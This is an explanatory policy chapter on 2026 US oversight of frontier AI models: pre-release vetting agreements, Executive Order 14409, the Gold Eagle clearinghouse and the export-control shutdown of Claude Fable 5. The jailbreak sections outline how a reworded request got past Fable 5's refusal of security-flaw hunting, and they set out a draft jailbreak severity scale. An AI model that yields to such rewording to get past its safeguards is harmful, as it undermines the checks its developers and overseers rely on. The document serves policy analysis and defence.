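In early May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new AI models before release. A working group of officials and technology executives would design the review process. The possible reviewers included the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Some officials wanted the government to see models before release but not to have the power to block them. The White House called talk of an order "speculation", but it had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. People at the leading companies said they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*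 (2026).

The government had no legal power to demand such reviews, so it relied on agreements. On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover joint research and evaluations before and after release, and allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Also on 5 May, Lehane disclosed that OpenAI had given the government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided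 GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*).

The agreements gave officials early knowledge of what a model could do, but it was unclear what would happen after a worrying result. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the government had not disclosed the agreements' details or any controls it might seek based on the tests. According to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026), the Commerce Department removed its announcement from its website on 11 May without explanation.

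CAISI was also a fragile institution to rely on for this work. The administration had dismissed its previous director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, within days and replaced him with Chris Fall. In January, Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the centre, but even the America First Policy Institute considered the centre underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts. Goldman (2026) describes these problems in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*.

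### The argument over vetting

Hassett made the boldest public case for vetting on 6 May, when he proposed that companies release potentially dangerous models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale, so the comparison implied that the government would have to approve a model's release. More modest arguments for vetting did not depend on government approval. Early testing could give the operators of banks and power grids warning before a dangerous capability became widely available, and companies might fix problems sooner if they knew that outsiders would look for them. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access.

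Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the drug comparison failed on technical grounds. A trial can measure a drug's fixed chemical properties, but a language model can respond to a nearly unlimited range of requests, so Lyons argued in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that an official certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security". This is a good argument against declaring a model safe, but a weaker one against testing for a particular danger, as AISI did. A successful simulated attack gives officials useful information, even if a failed one proves little.

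Lyons also warned that compliance costs would favour established companies over start-ups, and saw this as one reason OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had similarly accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it talked up dangers to get rules that would hurt its competitors. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* added that mandatory tests would slow American developers while foreign ones carried on, and could be used against open-source competitors. The effects would depend on how the rules were designed, since a few weeks of testing for a handful of the most capable models would burden start-ups far less than a licence for every new model.

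Lyons argued that Project Glasswing showed government vetting was unnecessary, since Anthropic had found the problem and restricted the model without any mandate. But Anthropic's caution doesn't guarantee that other companies will be cautious, especially when they can gain customers by releasing first.

The political objection was harder to answer. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, feared that any administration able to delay a release could extract concessions. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Loesel described how China began by requiring companies to register their algorithms and later withheld approval from models that did not reflect "core socialist values". An American government might start by asking for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagreed with federal policy. Judge Lin's March ruling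 on retaliation against Anthropic made this fear plausible. Loesel preferred voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release, but that does not remove the risk entirely, because a company that depends on official goodwill may find it hard to refuse a request.

On the evening of Hassett's remark, Wiles tried to calm the industry by writing on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (The Daily Signal, *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, 2026). Sacks, who had left his post in March but still advised Trump, argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of constraining American companies. Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saw a national security emergency that called for some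 federal role, according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). Even those who wanted evaluations disagreed about who should run them, and the intelligence agencies competed with Commerce for the role. The dispute continued during the drafting of an executive order, which Trump postponed on 21 May and signed in June.

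## The June executive order on early government access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after calling off a ceremony for a nearly identical text. The order created a voluntary process for giving the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities, and a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. It binds federal agencies but not developers. Agencies had 30 days for most of the work on cyber defence and 60 days to design the early-access process.

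### The postponement in May

Trump had planned to sign the first version of the order in the Oval Office on Thursday 21 May. Technology executives were already travelling to Washington when he cancelled. He told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

That draft would have let developers give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Zuckerberg were developing their own advanced models. Sacks had attended briefings on the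 order that week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. But he then told Trump that voluntary vetting could become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration might make it compulsory.

One source gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted" ("doomers" is a dismissive term for people who fear an AI catastrophe). Politico also reported that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

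Officials were also divided. Hegseth thought the draft too weak, a White House official told The Daily Beast, while Cairncross wanted something that industry would accept. Commerce and the intelligence agencies competed over who should test models. The intelligence agencies had a reasonable case, since CAISI's staff do not necessarily have access to classified information or the NSA's expertise in hacking. People in industry asked why the Treasury would take charge of software flaws and whether a company could let allied governments test a model during the 90 days.

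Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to go much further. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him that week to require tests and government approval before companies released powerful models. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 87 per cent of Republican voters favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and so has a stake in the result, but the margin is large.

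Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that models would only become more powerful, so the White House could not put off a policy forever. Bessent also wanted the order settled because possible talks with China about a similar arrangement were on hold until the administration had a policy at home. Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on Monday 1 June. Trump approved a 30-day version that night and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

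### How the signed order differs from the draft

A comparison of the texts by the lobbying firm BGR shows only two changes that matter. The order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The draft had listed only the director of NIST, who works under the Commerce Secretary.

The May draft already contained, word for word, the order's promise not to create a licensing system. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for that language. If so, they got it into the draft before Trump cancelled the first signing.

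Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won a battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Cooksey is right that the text barely changed, but cutting 60 days from the review makes a big difference in this industry. GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview within about a month, so a 90-day wait could have used up a developer's whole lead. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days.

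### Cyber defence and prosecutions

The order opens by crediting American success in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Section 2 mostly concerns the government's own computers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, set a 2 July deadline for the Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems to give priority to defending their networks, and for CISA to issue directives to civilian agencies.

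CISA also had to help other defenders get AI tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which had little chance of joining Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The White House budget office was to check whether existing grant programmes could pay for AI tools that detect flaws, and the federal personnel office had 60 days to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

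In Section 4, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit other crimes during a break-in. The section creates no new offence and relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. Although the Supreme Court narrowed the computer fraud law in 2021, the law firm Ropes & Gray advised businesses to check whether their own agents might exceed their permitted access.

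### The benchmark and the 30 days

Section 3, on new models, required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on them by 1 August. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and Pentagon officials. The order does not mention CAISI.

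By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It would let a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next.

Suppose a company finishes a model in the autumn, once this framework exists, and wants to sell it quickly. Only the 30-day period below comes from the order, and the other periods are illustrative.

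On day 0, the company asks whether its model is covered. It could release the model at once without asking, but because the tests are classified, it might never learn whether the model crossed the threshold, and it would lose the chance to see the NSA's assessment. The order sets no deadline for an answer, but it lets companies ask about models still under development, so a company in a hurry would ask before training ended.

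On **day 10**, the NSA replies that the model is covered. This creates no legal duty, so the company could still refuse access and launch the model. But after a serious attack, the company would find it hard to explain why it had released a model that the NSA had just found to be unusually good at hacking.

**From day 10 to day 40**, the government uses the model, and the company negotiates terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and what officials may do with the model. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine those terms closely because they would be handing over a valuable unreleased product. The order does not state the purpose of the access, but WIRED reported that officials said they aimed to find and fix weaknesses before the public could use the model. But the NSA also spies on foreign computers, and undiscovered flaws are useful for that too.

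On day 40, the first trusted partners, perhaps banks, power companies and makers of widely used software, receive the model. The company and officials have chosen them together, and the order gives neither side the final say. A company that refused to let officials help choose would keep control of its early customers but might lose the government's cooperation. Under the May draft, the partners might not have received the model until day 100.

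On day 70, the company releases the model to everyone, having chosen to give its partners a 30-day head start. Under the May draft, the release could have come on day 130.

The order's 30 days end when the company gives the model to "other trusted partners", although many news reports described them as a review before public release. The order sets no timetable for public release and does not define "trusted partner". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the partners' early access could last indefinitely, leaving a powerful model with the government and a favoured group of companies. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warned companies that rely on frontier models of possible delays.

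### What "voluntary" means in the order

A company that refused to take part would face no fine or ban under the order. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump gave up little by accepting this limit. Just Security notes that the order cites no particular statute as its basis, and argues that the courts would have quickly blocked compulsory permits without one.

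The disclaimer is also narrow, because it limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against a model, whether or not its developer had followed the voluntary process.

The signed order also does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. In May, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft would put off that question. Officials could ask the company to add safeguards or wait, but section 3 gives them no power to require either.

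Companies could still find it awkward to refuse. A White House official told The Daily Beast in May that all the companies had agreed to "abide by" the earlier version. Ropes & Gray expected informal pressure on companies that stayed out while their competitors joined. After the agencies finished the framework in August, critics called the arrangement de facto licensing.

The order drew criticism from people who usually disagree about regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, attacked the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", quoted by Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both objections have some basis. The government could not enforce the process, but it could use it to pressure a company that needed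 its goodwill.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the order was a step in the right direction but worried about the NSA director's discretion. He told O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, that officials could "weaponize" it against companies they were fighting with, such as Anthropic. Secrecy makes this risk worse, because outsiders cannot check whether the NSA has applied the same threshold to everyone. Some secrecy is justified, because attackers could use published tests to choose models, and developers could use them to tune a model to stay just below the threshold.

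Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. OpenAI wanted to go further, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would press Washington for mandatory evaluations. CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that much would change for these companies, because they already had testing agreements with CAISI. The new elements for them were the NSA's role and the government's part in choosing early customers.

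### What the benchmark does not cover

Under Executive Order 14409, whether a model is "covered" depends only on its computer security capabilities. A model that could guide a novice towards a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process, though Biden's broader definition of a dangerous model would have included it. CAISI still works on biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but a bad result does not trigger any of the steps in the order.

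The order does not deal with models that act against their developers' wishes either. Section 4 mentions AI agents only as tools of people who break the law. The benchmark may give a partial warning, because an agent's skill at hacking affects how much damage it could do if it acted against its developers' wishes. However, the benchmark does not measure how likely the agent is to act that way.

The order mentions jobs only in its instruction to hire more cybersecurity specialists. CSIS observed that it did not address Americans' anxiety about AI's effect on employment or about data centres near their homes. The narrow scope was deliberate. On the day of the signing, the White House wrote that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and called such oversight government overreach.

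The new approach improves on Biden's reporting rules in one respect, which is that it tests what a model can do. Biden's rules used a computing threshold that was easy to apply but only a rough guide to danger. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a capability test is a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models, and that a future compulsory system would need one. Sacks had feared that a later administration would use the order as the basis for such a system.

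### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Section 2 also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws by 2 July with the NSA, CISA and industry volunteers. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in mid-July as Gold Eagle and said it had begun to receive and rank reports. The Treasury manages the project, and officials planned to use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Hegseth, who was still defending his designation of Anthropic in court, praised Gold Eagle as the "vanguard of America's cyber defense".

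AI tools can produce more reports of software flaws than maintainers can read, and several researchers may report the same flaw. Gold Eagle takes in reports through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software with AI features analyses and ranks the reports, then passes them to the institute's coordination centre, CERT/CC. The centre can then work with the affected software's developers to fix the flaw and decide when to make it public. Gold Eagle is also meant to remove duplicate reports, stop agencies from scanning the same code twice and tell operators of critical services which patches to install first.

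Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix vulnerabilities, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out. It also depends on companies choosing to share what they find, and GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reported experts' doubts that enough of them would. Ropes & Gray warned that a court might later force participants to disclose what they had shared, and advised them to check whether a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information would protect them.

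A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found security experts divided. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor saw "no need for the government to step in" and wanted the administration to rebuild CISA. Congress had put CISA in charge of warning people about flaws, but Trump had cut it back. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard had each launched their own coordination projects. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, a specialist in how researchers disclose flaws, thought a clearinghouse could bring "real value if it is executed well". But she said that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, and that the Treasury lacked the trust that CERT/CC and CISA had built with researchers over decades. She also worried that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract hostile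 governments and criminals.

Experts gave the most support to the plan to spread word of patches. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a hospital or water company what to fix first. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities, had joined and planned to pass on what it learned to its members, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. Speed matters because patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits, the security company Mandiant said in March.

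Repairing flaws may be harder to speed up than finding them. By April, developers had patched hardly any of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, and many open-source projects rely on volunteers. A ranked list would help developers decide what to fix first, but they would still have to write and test the patches. Gold Eagle had to work within agencies' existing resources, and the only grants the order mentions are for detecting more flaws.

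## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of new AI models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after the company had tightened a safeguard and promised closer cooperation. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS.

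### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic had deliberately made its safety classifiers overcautious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only these requests.

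Anthropic warned at the launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its testers, who included the American government and Britain's AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

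Anonymous sources disagree on whether the government had agreed to the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. The voluntary framework in Trump's June order did not yet exist, so no formal procedure could have recorded who agreed to what.

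Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly called the White House about it. Officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). On Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic several times. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company disabled both models that evening.

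### Why Americans lost access too

The letter left Americans free to use both models. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person here means anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the rule covered a student in Boston on a temporary visa, a customer in Berlin and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

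Anthropic said that the order took effect at once and that it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A user's location or billing address does not show citizenship. Verification was harder for business customers, many of whom had built the models into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee's request could reach Fable 5 through a company's internal tools or an automated agent. The law firm advised companies to find out which of their systems called the two models and which staff could access them.

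Andrew Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, thought that a complete shutdown might also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) does not spell out that purpose, but millions of American customers who had lost a product were presumably more likely to complain than foreigners alone. The legal risk is enough to explain the shutdown, though. Threatened with criminal penalties and given no grace period, few companies would have kept a service running while they worked out who was using it.

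### The law behind the letter

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations under it. He used an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, as Just Security notes, but no earlier letter had barred all foreigners.

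Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach "military-intelligence" users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials saw such a risk with the two models, but he did not explain which uses they feared or what evidence they had.

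The law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual support. But the rule concerns spies in a short list of countries, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off a hospital in Canada or a bank in Japan. The firm knew of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States by relying on the idea of a deemed export. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in California, the law treats this as sending the designs to India. The rule applies when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreigner. Most of the legal argument was about whether a person who uses an AI model receives technology or source code.

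Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably is not. A user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that technology is released only when it is revealed, not when someone merely could get access to it. The advisory opinions behind the department's long-held position on remote software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access, evidently because its supporters thought the department lacked that power.

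Commerce had two possible replies. One was that access to a model gives away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

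The other reply is that a model's answers may be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Working attack code might qualify, but a recipe or a letter to a landlord would not, and Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole. Rozenshtein argues that to justify such a broad restriction, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

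Export law fits model weights much better, and the unenforced Biden diffusion rule had covered them. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights would have affected only the foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein observed that such a control might keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that a model's answers are "informational materials", which sanctions law protects from government control. Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week later, so there was little left for an injunction to block.

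### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Fortune (2026) reports that he also denied any connection between the order and the Pentagon dispute.

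Other officials went further, anonymously. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The outlet reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The official claimed that when the government called, Anthropic replied that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unreachable. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

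A source close to Anthropic, also unnamed, disputed nearly all of this to Fox Business. The source said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, the first call was a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, with no details given, and the company never refused to fix anything. Neither side has published a record of the calls, so the 90-minute request and the alleged refusal are both unverified. The two accounts are not entirely incompatible, because an executive who asks for evidence before withdrawing a product may seem cooperative to colleagues but obstructive to an official who thinks the matter is urgent.

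Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris of Luta Security to read Amazon's paper on the jailbreak. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but accepted a reworded one. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and did not think it counted as a bypass.

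Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

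These are the only published test results in the dispute. They come from the company with the most to lose, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them without Amazon's paper. Still, Anthropic named the models and what they did, and Moussouris, who had read the paper, reached a similar view. Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, also told Axios that the findings did not seem unique to Anthropic's models. Officials published nothing to support the claim that the jailbreak gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5.

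But Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule out the worrying possibility that the same rewording would get Fable 5 to find flaws in well-tested software that only a model of its class could find. Amazon's researchers used flaws that people already knew about or had planted, so it is no surprise that weaker models could find some of them too. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published results don't settle that. An official who had just learned that a mild rewording worked on easy code had some reason to wonder whether it would also work on harder code.

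### The return of the two models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials online over the weekend and went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations. He exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so none of them had to sort staff by nationality. The licence requirement remained for everyone else and for all use of Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers.

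Four days later Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, and Anthropic continued to discuss with officials which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had warned. Someone has to understand a flaw to repair it, so a classifier that makes Fable 5 worse at finding flaws is likely to make it worse at fixing them.

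Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary is accurate, it is awkward for the department, because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later pointed to CAISI when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the models' risks. Safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious weakness, but the officials who ordered the shutdown have not shown that these did.

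The company also made four commitments:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and take part in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
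- It will work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for testing frontier models.

Lutnick described the agreement slightly differently in his letter. According to the Atlantic Council, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 would remain restricted to approved American organisations. Since the same letter ended the licence requirement, that restriction seems to depend on Anthropic's agreement with the department.

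The original order was entirely about users' nationality, but Anthropic announced nothing about the nationality of Fable 5's users. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear how the company had dealt with access by foreigners. Most likely, Commerce wanted a repaired safeguard and a more cooperative company, and used export law because it was the quickest way to get them.

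### A score for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trick that makes a model swear to one that makes it write ransomware. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that pose no practical danger, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

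An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds up the results. The total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise if, for instance, the jailbreak has exposed a severe new flaw in widely used software. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, the assessor rates it CJS-0 without further scoring.

Amazon's finding makes a useful test of the scale:

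| Measure | What the assessor asks | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond tools they already have? | Nowhere, on Anthropic's tests. Very far, if it opened the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials claimed. |
| Breadth | On how many different targets and kinds of attack does it work? | Few, if it only opened routine defensive work. Many, on the officials' account. |
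| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill in using AI does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | The wording was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps to produce test scripts. |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Hard at first, because Amazon reported it privately. Easy within days, once the press had described it. |

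On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, which makes it a CJS-0 however simple or well known it was. On the officials' account, it would get the top score for capability gain and a high score for breadth, probably placing it in one of the upper levels. In June, the scale would have shown both sides that they needed to try the technique on difficult code and compare Fable 5's results with those of weaker models, though it would not have settled the argument.

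The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what other available tools can do, so the same jailbreak becomes less severe as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is a sensible way to decide whether withdrawing one company's model would protect anybody. It is less useful for judging the total danger from attackers, since a capability can drop to zero because several companies have released it.

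Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with CVSS, the system that rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Security teams relied on CVSS scores for years to decide what to patch first, although the scores do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how important the affected machine is. A jailbreak score has a similar limit, because the same technique is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it grades, and would prefer that an independent security body maintain it.

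CNAS had proposed its own four measures on 26 June. They overlap with Anthropic's, but one, "depth", covers some of what Anthropic's draft leaves out by measuring whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also during an agent's long tasks. CNAS wanted CAISI and the NSA to run the process. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, test it on other companies' models and then choose a proportionate response, such as a patch, identity checks for users or, at worst, a shutdown.

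### Speed, secrecy and equal treatment

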